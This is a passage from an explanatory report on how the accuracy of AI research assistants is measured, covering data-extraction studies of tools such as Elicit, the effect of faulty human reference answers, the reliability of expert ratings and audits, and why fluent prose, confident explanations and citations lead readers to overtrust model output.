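"Correct" means the share of decided abstracts on which the answer was right. Stricter agreement rules are more accurate but decide fewer abstracts. On the drug question, requiring two of three models to agree decided 99.8% of the abstracts with 92.9% accuracy, while requiring all three decided 76.1% with 98.2% accuracy. Including a weak model reduced the number of abstracts decided but did little harm to accuracy, because it mostly failed to agree with the others.

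The rule works because different models' mistakes often differ. This helps more with numbers than with yes-or-no questions, where two wrong models always give the same answer.

Courvoisier and colleagues conclude that several combinations outperform the human standard, but the models skipped the abstracts on which they disagreed, probably the hard ones, while people had to answer them all. A better comparison would include people's work on the skipped abstracts. With the four-of-five rule on the drug question, the models get 0.866 × 0.978 = 84.7% of all abstracts right. To match the 96.3% of the all-human process, people would have to be right on about 87% of the remaining abstracts. A single reviewer is right 89.4% of the time on average but would do worse on the hard ones, so two reviewers and an adjudicator may still be necessary there, though they would have to read only about one abstract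 in seven.

### Scoring AI against answers that are sometimes wrong

Most tests of AI extraction do not correct their reference standard as Courvoisier and colleagues did. The effect on the score is easy to work out for yes-or-no questions. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *h* the accuracy of the human reference, and suppose for now that their errors are independent. The model matches the reference if both are right, which has probability *ah*, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*). The measured accuracy is therefore

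*m* = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

With *h* = 0.963, the accuracy of two reviewers and an adjudicator on the drug question, the formula gives these results.

| True accuracy of the model | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% | 87.0% |
| 95% | 91.7% |
| 99% | 95.4% |
| 100% | 96.3% |

A perfect model appears to get 3.7% of the answers wrong because of errors in the reference. A model that is wrong 1% of the time appears to be wrong 4.6% of the time. As models improve, human errors make up a larger share of their apparent errors. For numbers, two independent mistakes rarely produce the same value, so the second term is nearly zero and the measured accuracy is close to *ah*.

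Solving the formula for *a* also gives an estimate of the true accuracy from the measured one: *a* = (*m* + *h* − 1)/(2*h* − 1). A measured accuracy of 95% would then mean a true accuracy of 98.6%. This correction is valid only if the errors are independent, so it may not apply to every published score.

Shared errors push the score the other way. If *s* is the share of questions that both the model and the reference get wrong, the measured accuracy becomes

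*m* = *a* + *h* − 1 + 2*s*.

Measured accuracy is higher than the true accuracy *a* when *s* is greater than (1 − *h*)/2, that is, when the model repeats more than half of the reference's mistakes. Suppose a model is 95% accurate and gives the same wrong answer as the reference on 3% of the questions. Its measured accuracy is 0.95 + 0.963 − 1 + 0.06 = 97.3%. A perfect model scores 96.3%, so the worse model ranks above it.

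A model and a human can make the same error for several reasons. A badly written abstract can mislead both. Developers may refine a prompt until the model's answers match the human ones, including those that are wrong. A person who builds the reference answers by checking a model's output may also accept some of its mistakes. It is uncertain how common such errors are, although *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* found that whenever Elicit and a human reviewer extracted the same information, it was correct.

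Some studies cannot detect mistakes that two teams share. In the planned test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, a senior researcher will check the paper only where the two teams' answers differ. The comparison between the teams will remain fair, since each shared mistake raises both scores equally, but both accuracy figures will be somewhat too high.

Lizheng Shi, a professor at Tulane University, argues in AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026) that reviewers already tolerate some mistakes when people do all the work, so the field should judge AI-assisted reviews mainly by whether the process is credible and transparent. Good documentation helps other people recheck an answer, but it does not measure how many answers are wrong, and a team can thoroughly document a poor process.

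### Elicit's accuracy claims

Elicit's published accuracy figures for its data extraction range from 94% to 99.4%, but they come from very different tests. In 2025 Elicit reported 94% accuracy on 128 answers that it had vetted thoroughly. A language model marked the results using both the vetted answers and the papers. Elicit defended this method on the grounds that marking by language models had agreed with manual marking 89% of the time. That leaves 11% disagreement, which is larger than the 6% error rate the marker was used to measure. If the marker had made independent mistakes on 11% of the answers, in both directions, even a perfect tool could not have scored more than 89% on average. Either the marker was more accurate on this set than in the earlier comparison, or its mistakes tended to favour Elicit.

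The 99.4% figure comes from VDI/VDE, a German consulting firm that used Elicit for a review of educational interventions. The firm compared Elicit's results with experts' manual extraction and found 1,502 correct values and 9 incorrect ones. This is an impressive result for one customer's project, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on harder material such as the outcomes of clinical trials.

Elicit also cites a test by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in which the tool had almost no false negatives, meaning that it rarely failed to give information that was in the papers. *Elicit AI Data Extraction Guide for Clinical Papers* (2026), by the consulting firm IntuitionLabs, adds that the false positive rate was 27%. Elicit had answered all but one of 363 questions about papers on fisheries, and a tool that nearly always answers will have almost no false negatives, whether or not its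 answers are correct.

In May 2026 Elicit put its accuracy at 96% for extracting methods, participants and interventions. This matches the result of *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* (Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Pfizer and Elicit. The study compared Elicit's answers with the tables published in 28 Cochrane reviews and found 95.6% accuracy on 319 extraction tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 93% to 97%. The tables are a human reference standard, so the formula above applies, and the true accuracy could be higher or lower. The larger limitation is that the test left out the reviewed studies' results, the numbers a meta-analysis combines.

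Elicit's strongest kind of evidence is a randomised noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a preset margin. According to Elicit, its hallucination rate of 1.0% across 5,100 data points matched that of experienced human reviewers. IntuitionLabs describes a February 2026 preprint that may report the same trial. The preprint compared people using Elicit with people working alone on 50 randomised trials of treatments for chronic disease, and found that those using Elicit finished 24.82 minutes sooner on average, based on self-reported times.

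A hallucination rate counts made-up values but not missing ones, so a rate of 1.0% does not mean 99% accuracy. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, about 1% of the values that people and Claude entered were wrong, but around 10% of all elements were wrong when missed values were counted as errors. Elicit could have the same hallucination rate as people and still extract fewer values.

### Independent tests of Elicit

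In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025) examined completeness using 20 randomised trials from FIT-Nursing Care, a Swiss and German-language platform where one trained reviewer summarises each study and a second checks the summary. In August and September 2024, they used Elicit to extract seven items from each trial, then sorted the 140 answers into four groups.

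| Elicit's answer compared with the human one | Share |
|---|---|
| More: correct information that the person had left out | 29.3% |
| Equal | 20.7% |
| Partially equal: some of the same information, but important data missing | 45.7% |
| Deviating: different or wrong | 4.3% |

The same table can put Elicit's accuracy at 96% or 50%, depending on whether incomplete answers count as errors. Only 4.3% of its answers deviated from the human ones, which gives an accuracy of 95.7%, almost exactly the figure in Tang and colleagues' study. But half of the answers were either wrong or lacked important data.

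Elicit did best on study design, where it gave more detail than the reviewer for all 20 trials, and worst on the effects of the treatment, where 19 of its 20 answers were incomplete. This is a problem for systematic reviews because their purpose is to assess effects, while study design is easy to identify. Bianchi and colleagues add that an incomplete answer is not always bad, because Elicit may have prioritised different details from the reviewer. Extra information is not always useful either. Elicit has also changed since the test. For example, it could not read figures then, but the company says it now can.

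*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (2025) tested Elicit and ChatGPT on 30 articles from three reviews and reported more favourable results. Measured against data that two people had extracted, Elicit had 92% precision and 92% recall, and ChatGPT had 91% precision and 89% recall.

The results of such tests may differ partly because users write their instructions differently. Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, wrote 90 prompts for seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences. They refined each prompt on eight articles until its accuracy exceeded 87%, or for at most five rounds, and 70 of the 90 passed that threshold. Accuracy tended to be lower on eight new articles per review.

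Some of this drop is unsurprising. A prompt that extracts one value per article passes if it makes at most one mistake in eight, and a mediocre prompt can do that by luck, especially with five attempts. Even a prompt that gets all eight right could have a true accuracy as low as 68%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. A scientist who tunes a prompt on a few papers should therefore test it on others before trusting it with the rest.

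With Elicit's help, Lagisz and colleagues also found eight errors in the human-extracted data, less than 1% of the total. There may be more, because they would have missed any mistakes that Elicit repeated.

In their last test, the researchers repeated the extraction from different user accounts. The values matched 90% of the time, the supporting quotes 46% and the stated reasoning 30%. When they switched to Elicit's high-accuracy mode, 77% of the values, 10% of the quotes and none of the reasoning matched. Different quotes can support the same value equally well, since papers often repeat a sample size in the abstract, the methods and a table. But two colleagues checking the same cell may see different quotes, and one quote may make a mistake easier to spot than the other.

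## How reliably experts judge whole reports

A checker can look up a trial's sample size, but there is no single correct summary of a research field. Two good summaries of the same literature may cite different papers and stress different findings. Developers of AI research assistants therefore ask experts to read and rate the assistants' reports. The value of these ratings depends largely on how many errors the experts notice.

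### What an expert's preference measures

The best-known result of this kind concerns OpenScholar, a research assistant that searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts a cited answer, then criticises and revises it. Its developers published their evaluation in *Nature* in February 2026. According to the University of Washington, where part of the team works, 16 scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers to those written by experts 51% of the time. The figure was 70% when OpenScholar ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model than its own, and 32% when GPT-4o answered alone, without OpenScholar's search.

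The scientists could also declare a tie, so the 51% does not imply an even split. The study's preprint, *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), gives the full breakdown. The last three columns show how far the AI answers scored above or below the experts' answers on five-point scales.

| System | AI answer preferred | Tie | Expert's answer preferred | Organisation | Coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
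| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| OpenScholar, own model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | +0.8 | +0.9 | 0.0 |

Coverage seems to have mattered most. OpenScholar's own model wrote answers that were less organised and less relevant than the experts', yet it won more often than it lost. GPT-4o alone wrote better organised answers that covered less, and it usually lost. Three systems is a small sample, but the scientists' written explanations fit the same pattern. Of 59 sampled explanations, 29% mentioned coverage, 23% relevance, 12% organisation and 9% citations.

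OpenScholar's answers were much longer than the experts', so they could cover more. Its two versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words in the published study, against 424 for the experts, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026). To test whether length explained the preference, Asai and colleagues took OpenScholar's answers to 50 of the questions and had GPT-4o shorten them to about 333 words. The scientists still preferred the AI answer or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full answers. This suggests that length alone explains little of the preference, though style might explain some of it, since GPT-4o rewrote the answers as it shortened them.

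The shortened answers also scored higher for coverage than the full ones had, 4.6 against 4.38, even though a summary cannot cover more than the text it summarises. The 50 questions may have been easier, but the scientists' coverage scores may also have depended on how easily they could find the content.

None of the scales covered correctness. Asai and colleagues measured it separately, along with citation accuracy, mostly with automatic methods. The scientists were free to take mistakes into account, but they spent only about five minutes on each comparison. Reading a 424-word answer and a 706-word one at 240 words a minute takes almost that long, which leaves almost no time to open a cited paper. In the same study, GPT-4o without search invented 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% in biomedicine, yet the scientists rated about 70% of its answers as useful. The citation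 figures may come from different questions than the ones the scientists saw, but the scientists probably rated many answers without looking up the references.

The human answers also set a modest standard, since PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote them in about an hour each. The preferences are good evidence that scientists find OpenScholar's answers more useful to read than an hour's work by a junior colleague, but they are very weak evidence of how many statements in those answers are true. The press release, Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), fairly described the preferred answers as "more helpful", while the Times Higher Education headline goes beyond what a preference can show. Both also report the developers' caution that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

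Later evaluations have kept much of this design. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), one reference set has 200 reports that three experts each scored for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and instruction-following. Their agreement was 68%. *DRBench Pro* (2026) uses the mean of three PhD-level raters' scores for breadth, depth and overall quality. A rater may count correctness towards overall quality, but the score does not show how much it counted. Averaging three scores cancels some random differences between raters but does not correct for an error that all three overlooked.

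### Ten specialists who counted flaws

*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) required much closer reading. Ten headache specialists from the United States and Canada, with an average of 21.9 years of medical experience, each answered one clinical question in 200–300 words with citations. Three AI systems answered the same ten questions. All three used the same software to search the medical database PubMed and summarise abstracts, but each ran on a different model, either Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1.

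Each specialist then judged all four summaries for five questions they had not answered, without knowing who had written each summary. For correctness, completeness and conciseness, they started at 10 and took off a point for every flaw. They rated usefulness directly. The 200 assessments took more than 120 hours, or about 36 minutes each.

| Written by | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Usefulness |
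|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 9.14 | 8.86 | 9.52 | 8.14 |
| Claude Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 9.52 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.76 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 8.48 | 6.12 |

The specialist's summary was the favourite in 26 of 50 evaluations, about twice as many as random choice among four would give. Its average rank was 3.1, where 4 is best, so it beat about 70% of the AI summaries beside it. OpenScholar with GPT-4o had beaten human experts at the same rate. These results are compatible because the headache specialists had decades more experience than OpenScholar's human writers, and the AI systems they competed with worked from abstracts. The AI summaries also date from early 2025, so current models can probably do better.

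The scores and the preferences differ. The raters judged Sonnet's summaries to be as correct and concise as the specialists', but scored them 0.8 points lower for usefulness, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). One specialist commented that "the metrics only get you so far". In their comments, the specialists praised authoritative references, practical details such as doses, and writers who interpreted the studies instead of listing them.

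Hiding the authors' names only partly worked. The specialists identified the human summary in 32 of 50 attempts (64%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They cited its focus, references and typing errors as clues. Someone who recognises a colleague's work may judge it more kindly, but the published scores do not allow a test of this. At least one specialist who correctly identified the human summary did not favour it, and called GPT-4o's "perhaps more useful" because it gave dosing ranges.

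A more basic limit of the correctness score is that it counts only the flaws raters noticed. A summary with one noticed error would score 9 even if it contained four more that raters missed. The specialists deducted an average of 0.86 points from their colleagues' summaries and 0.88 from Sonnet's. They deducted fewer points for made-up content from Sonnet's summaries than from their colleagues', possibly because they could not trace a colleague's clinical opinion to a reference. To find out how many errors experts miss, researchers need statements they already know to be true or false.

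### Testing experts with known answers

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) hid such statements among the claims that experts were checking in AI-written research reports. They had first tried to verify some reports themselves. A report could contain hundreds of checkable statements, and a single hard one could take hours to check. Opening a claim's citation was not enough to establish whether the claim was true, because the cited paper might be outdated or disputed, and a claim that combined several papers might have no citation at all. The checker then had to find the relevant studies, read the technical details and decide what they showed together.

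Small differences in specialism made this harder. One test case involved two branches of language model research: reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good answers, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Specialists in either branch took longer and made more errors when checking a report on the other. Huang and colleagues give no figures for the size of this effect. They also found that a second checker helped less than expected. A second checker whose field was slightly different from the report's often agreed with the first without independently confirming the report.

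Huang and colleagues tried to design the main study to favor the experts. They recruited PhD students who had published as first authors in their fields, had them propose research questions on their own topics, and let them choose the resulting reports they felt most confident checking. The experts knew that some of the claims were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

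A quarter of the claims were tests. The researchers made false ones by altering real sentences from the reports, for example by reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualifier or attaching the wrong citation. They chose narrow facts for the true ones and confirmed them in the cited source. The final test set had 143 of these claims, 120 false and 23 true.

Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly (60.8%), whereas someone who rejected every claim unread would have been right on 84%. A more useful measure is the detection rate, the share of false claims that a checker marks as false. The experts' detection rate was between 53% (64 of 120), if they recognised all 23 true claims, and 73% (87 of 120), if they wrongly rejected all 23. They therefore missed between 27% and 47% of the errors, in their own fields and in reports of their choice.

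Planted errors may be harder or easier to spot than those that AI systems make on their own. The experts also had limited time, spending somewhat over 400 hours on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across several rounds of checking. They might well have caught more errors if they had spent hours on each claim, but few readers of AI reports will spend that long either.

### What repeated auditing changed

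Huang and colleagues then used AI fact-checkers to challenge the experts' labels. When a fact-checker's verdict differed from the current label, the expert read the fact-checker's reasons and evidence and decided which of the two was better supported. The experts knew that both the AI's verdicts and their own contained mistakes, but not how good the fact-checkers were.

The experts went through three such audits, each with a stronger fact-checker. Their accuracy on the known claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to about 86%, and then to 90.9%. The published percentages for the first audit correspond to these counts.

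| Expert's first verdict | AI's verdict | Claims | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| All claims | | 143 | 115 |

Experts and the AI disagreed on 63 claims. The experts were initially right on 23 of these and the AI on 40. After comparing the arguments, the experts were right on 51, which made them more accurate than the AI. They corrected 32 of their wrong answers and abandoned only four right ones.

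The audit did not catch the 16 claims that both had got wrong, because no disagreement prompted a second look. New evidence from later fact-checkers exposed some of these shared errors. By the end, only 13 of the 143 labels were wrong, so the experts had caught at least 107 of the 120 false claims, or 89%.

Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the experts saw many of the same claims several times and Huang and colleagues had no comparison group that rechecked its answers without an AI fact-checker. The audits were fairly quick. All three together took 34.5% of the experts' time on the test set, and the first round of unaided checking took the other 65.5%. In a simulation, auditing a random three quarters of the disagreements gave almost the same final accuracy (89.5%), while auditing one quarter gave 76.2%.

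The AI fact-checker also exposed doubtful labels in older collections of scientific claims. In SciFact, the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" was labeled "true". The supporting study had found no convincing link for common variants of the CHEK2 gene, but a rare variant is known to raise the risk. In ExpertQA, another collection, the labels came from experts. Huang and colleagues had other experts recheck 30 disputed claims without seeing either verdict, and these experts sided with the AI on 28. They could use search engines and language models, so they may have relied on some of the same sources as the AI.

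### How high agreement can hide disagreement about errors

Most evaluations have no hidden claims with known answers, so researchers report how often two raters agree. This figure can look much more reassuring than it should. For example, in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 individual criticisms from peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. People wrote some of the reviews, and AI systems wrote the others. For 908 of the criticisms, a second scientist independently judged whether the point was correct.

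On the criticisms by human reviewers, the two scientists agreed 84.7% of the time. Yet Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was only 0.12. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

Chance agreement is high when both raters nearly always give the same answer. Suppose two people each mark 90% of criticisms as correct, choosing them at random. They will both say "correct" on 81% and both say "incorrect" on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. The scientists in the study marked about 90% of the human criticisms as correct, which puts chance agreement at 82.6%. Observed agreement was 84.7%, so kappa is (0.847 − 0.826)/(1 − 0.826) = 0.12.

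The counts behind these figures, which follow from the published percentages and sample sizes, make the problem easier to see.

| | Criticisms by human reviewers | Criticisms by AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Both scientists said "correct" | 470 | 273 |
| They disagreed | 87 | 42 |
| Both said "incorrect" | 11 | 25 |
| Agreement | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

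Of the 98 human criticisms that at least one scientist rejected as incorrect, both scientists rejected only 11. When one scientist rejected a human criticism, the other did so only about 20% of the time, compared with roughly 10% by chance. Agreement was much higher for the AI criticisms, at 54%.

Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement as 2*q*(1 − *q*) instead of *e*, where *q* is the average share of criticisms that the raters mark as correct. This estimate is small when almost all the answers fall into one category. For the human criticisms it is about 17%, and AC1 is 0.81, which is "almost perfect" by a common rule of thumb.

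Both statistics are correct, but they suit different purposes. AC1 is a reasonable measure of how often a second scientist would give the same verdict. Kappa is more informative about whether experts can pick out the wrong statements, because nearly all the agreement here is on points that both scientists accepted. The instructions may account for some of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues told the scientists to mark a criticism as "not correct" if they had even a slight doubt, or if it was unclear, and people differ in how easily they doubt.

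Experts also agree less when a question requires more judgement. In *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026), three experts read 24 papers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.92 for identifying a study's design and 0.75 for judging how credibly the researchers had applied it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a similar contrast for papers on microbes and cancer. The experts all gave different answers to 7.7% of multiple-choice items but 19.8% of rating-scale items, most often when they had to give an overall score. Rating scales may offer more ways to disagree, which could explain part of that gap.

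### Can experts measure a system that is better than they are?

Experts' verdicts are arguably not reliable enough to serve as the standard, because an evaluation that treats them as correct will penalise a better system for being right where the experts are wrong. Faulty reference answers in data extraction cause the same problem. In Huang and colleagues' study, a perfect fact-checker would have agreed with the unaided experts on only 60.8% of the known claims.

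Agreement rates alone cannot show that an AI judge is more accurate than experts. If experts make independent mistakes, a more accurate judge will agree with each of them more often than they agree with one another, but a judge that has learned the experts' most common bias could produce the same pattern. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial research tool, found this pattern. Agreement (kappa) between an AI judge and an expert was 0.59 for one model and 0.55 for another, compared with 0.48 between two experts. The evaluators rightly interpret this with caution, as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it".

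The argument goes too far if it means that experts can never recognise an answer better than their own. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (October 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and the answers. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but the team doubts that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the problems right.

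The team could score answers outside its members' expertise because each answer is a number, or a short list of numbers, that is hard to guess. If two independent calculations give the same number, both are almost certainly right. If they differ, a physicist can check the steps to find the mistake, which is often much easier than solving the problem. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers showed that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use. The answer key therefore accepts the different conventions that the agents chose, since allowing only one could have marked correct answers wrong.

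The audits in Huang and colleagues' study also relied on errors being easier to recognise than to find. Experts who had missed an error could often recognise it once a fact-checker pointed it out and showed them the evidence. People can therefore evaluate a system that is somewhat better than they are, if they can check its reasons and are willing to change their own answers.

Huang and colleagues had AI fact-checkers audit one another, and it made little difference whether the stronger one audited the weaker or the reverse. They conclude that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does. If neither side has found the study that settles a question, the auditor can only choose between two incomplete cases.

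Audits of this kind do not reveal omissions. Huang and colleagues checked only the claims that reports made, so a report could leave out the most important trial in its field and still pass. To score omissions, evaluators need a list of what the report should have included, and different experts will write different lists. In Kim and colleagues' study, one human reviewer raised only about 26% of the points that another raised about the same paper. If reviewers picked their points independently, each would be finding about a quarter of all the points there are to find. The true share is probably lower, because both reviewers are more likely to notice the obvious points. Listing what a literature review should cover is a different task from finding faults in one paper, but experts may well vary as much in doing it.

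Several reviewers' lists are better than one, and AI systems can supply some of them. A single AI reviewer covered about as many of a human reviewer's points as another human did, and three AI reviewers together covered 46% of those points. But about 21% of the pairs of points from two different AI reviewers made the same criticism, compared with 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers. Because of this overlap, the number of omissions found grows more slowly than the number of AI reviewers.

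Broad conclusions, such as "the evidence favours early treatment", are also difficult to judge because they depend on which studies the writer included and how much weight each received. Two experts can check every step and still disagree, even if neither has made a mistake. This may be part of why Kosmos did worst on statements that combined data analysis with the literature. Expert panels also differ widely in their overall verdicts. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

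Repeated auditing can refine the label on a broad conclusion, but it is hard to tell whether the new label is better. Huang and colleagues knew that their audits had helped because they had planted claims whose answers they knew. For the true claims, they chose narrow facts that they could confirm. Nobody can prepare such a test claim for a question that experts disagree on.

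## Why fluent output is trusted too much

Checking a one-paragraph conclusion with 30 facts would take more than 12 hours at the pace of the experts in Huang and colleagues' study. Readers therefore leave most statements unchecked and judge them by how easily the text reads, how long it is, how confident it sounds, and whether it has exact figures and citations.

Clear prose, figures and references are some evidence that a human writer has read the sources. Someone who has not read the trials of a drug will struggle to write two clear pages about them, and normally has to open a paper to find a figure or a reference. A language model can produce all of these as easily when the content is wrong as when it is right. Readers who learned to rely on these cues from human writing will tend to trust the model's writing too much.

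### Ease of reading and judged truth

Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information processing fluency. To test whether it affects what people believe, Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often. They did so whether or not the statements were true, according to *Processing of veracity cues*, a later paper that describes the experiment.

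The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repetition has a larger effect, 0.49 standard deviations in a meta-analysis of 70 studies, and it also affects people who do not remember seeing the statement before. Wording also affects belief. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe an experiment in which people found "birds of a feather flock together" more believable than "birds of a feather flock conjointly".

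Other information sometimes outweighs ease of reading. In one experiment in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants judged statements only by whether they came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. Pictures, which presumably make a statement easier to process, had no effect. Knowing the source is less helpful to someone reading an AI summary, because every sentence in it comes from the same system.

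### When ease of reading is a good guide

Reber and Unkelbach argue that it can be reasonable to treat ease as a sign of truth. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an easily processed statement is true is

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true)P(true) / [P(easy | true)P(true) + P(easy | false)P(false)].

Reber and Unkelbach consider statements that have become easy to process through repetition, and assume that repetition has the same effect on true and false ones. P(easy | true) then equals P(easy | false), so by Bayes' theorem P(true | easy) = P(true). People who believe such statements will be right more than half the time if more than half of the statements they encounter are true. Reber and Unkelbach think this is usually so, because people mostly say what they believe and encyclopaedias contain few errors.

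This is a weak defence of ease as a cue to truth, because in the calculation ease adds nothing to what the reader already knew. In the example, 90% of the repeated statements are true, and people believe 60% of them, which makes their judgements right 58% of the time. If they believed every statement, they would be right 90% of the time. Similarly, a user who accepts an AI's answers at random would do better to accept them all, if most of the answers are correct.

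Ease of reading helps a reader distinguish true statements from false ones only if true ones tend to be easier to read. Suppose that 70% of the summaries people write on a topic are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones read well, compared with 40% of the unsound ones. Of 100 summaries, 68 would read well, 56 of them sound and 12 unsound. A summary that reads well therefore has an 82% chance of being sound, compared with 70% for summaries overall.

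Suppose that a model's summaries are also sound 70% of the time, but that 95% of both the sound and the unsound ones read well. A summary that reads well is still sound only 70% of the time. A reader who judges it by the standards of human writing will expect 18% of such summaries to be unsound, but 30% are. Readers would be more justified in trusting a more accurate model's summaries, but good writing still would not help them find the unsound ones.

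However, false statements may read less smoothly to people who know they are false. In experiments with arithmetic, participants found true calculations easier to read than false ones, apparently because of what they already believed. An expert may therefore notice an error that a newcomer would miss.

People can also learn to interpret ease of reading differently. Reber and Unkelbach describe a study by Unkelbach in which participants first read statements they knew to be true or false. For some participants, all the easy-to-read statements were false. These participants later judged unfamiliar statements true more often when they were hard to read. Scientists could in principle learn to ignore an AI's smooth prose, but they would need to find out regularly which of its statements were wrong, and those who rarely check get little of this feedback.

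### What a model's explanation tells the reader

The city experiment varied only the colour of short sentences, whereas *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used explanations that language models had written. The participants, 301 members of the public in the United States, saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

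The researchers also measured each model's confidence, the probability it gave to its answer, which users normally do not see. They then tested how well the model's confidence and the participants' estimates each distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

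| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal numbers gave some indication of which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of this to readers. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not detectably better at judging the answers.

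Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. This result is harder to interpret because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its questions right and PaLM 2 only 50%. Readers who expected the models to do as well as they do on ordinary questions would look overconfident on this set. The low AUC is stronger evidence because it does not depend on readers knowing the models' overall accuracy.

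A second experiment varied the length of the explanation and the confidence it expressed. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version, about 9 words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest. Both are lower than in the first experiment, perhaps because the wording now expressed confidence or doubt regardless of the model's actual confidence, which would have misled readers at every length.

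Readers trusted an answer less when the model said it was not sure. This suggests that a confident tone would be a useful cue if it matched the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgements in which tone and confidence matched. In these, readers' estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most readers did not know enough to replace an answer they doubted.

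Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound more confident than they are, though they tested neither. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Models also write the explanation after choosing an answer, so they may produce whatever text best fits that choice. Both problems could also affect AI research assistants. But the study's participants were lay people judging answers to short questions, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not carry over to scientists reading a report in their own field.

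### Citations as decoration

A citation is supposed to let readers check a statement, but it can raise trust even if nobody uses it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to at most three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, depending on their group.

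The researchers found the citations by searching Google for relevant pages after the model had answered, so none were sources the model had used. For some participants, they replaced these with links from other people's questions, so an answer about the Moon could cite a page about tax. The citations were therefore no evidence of how accurate the answer was.

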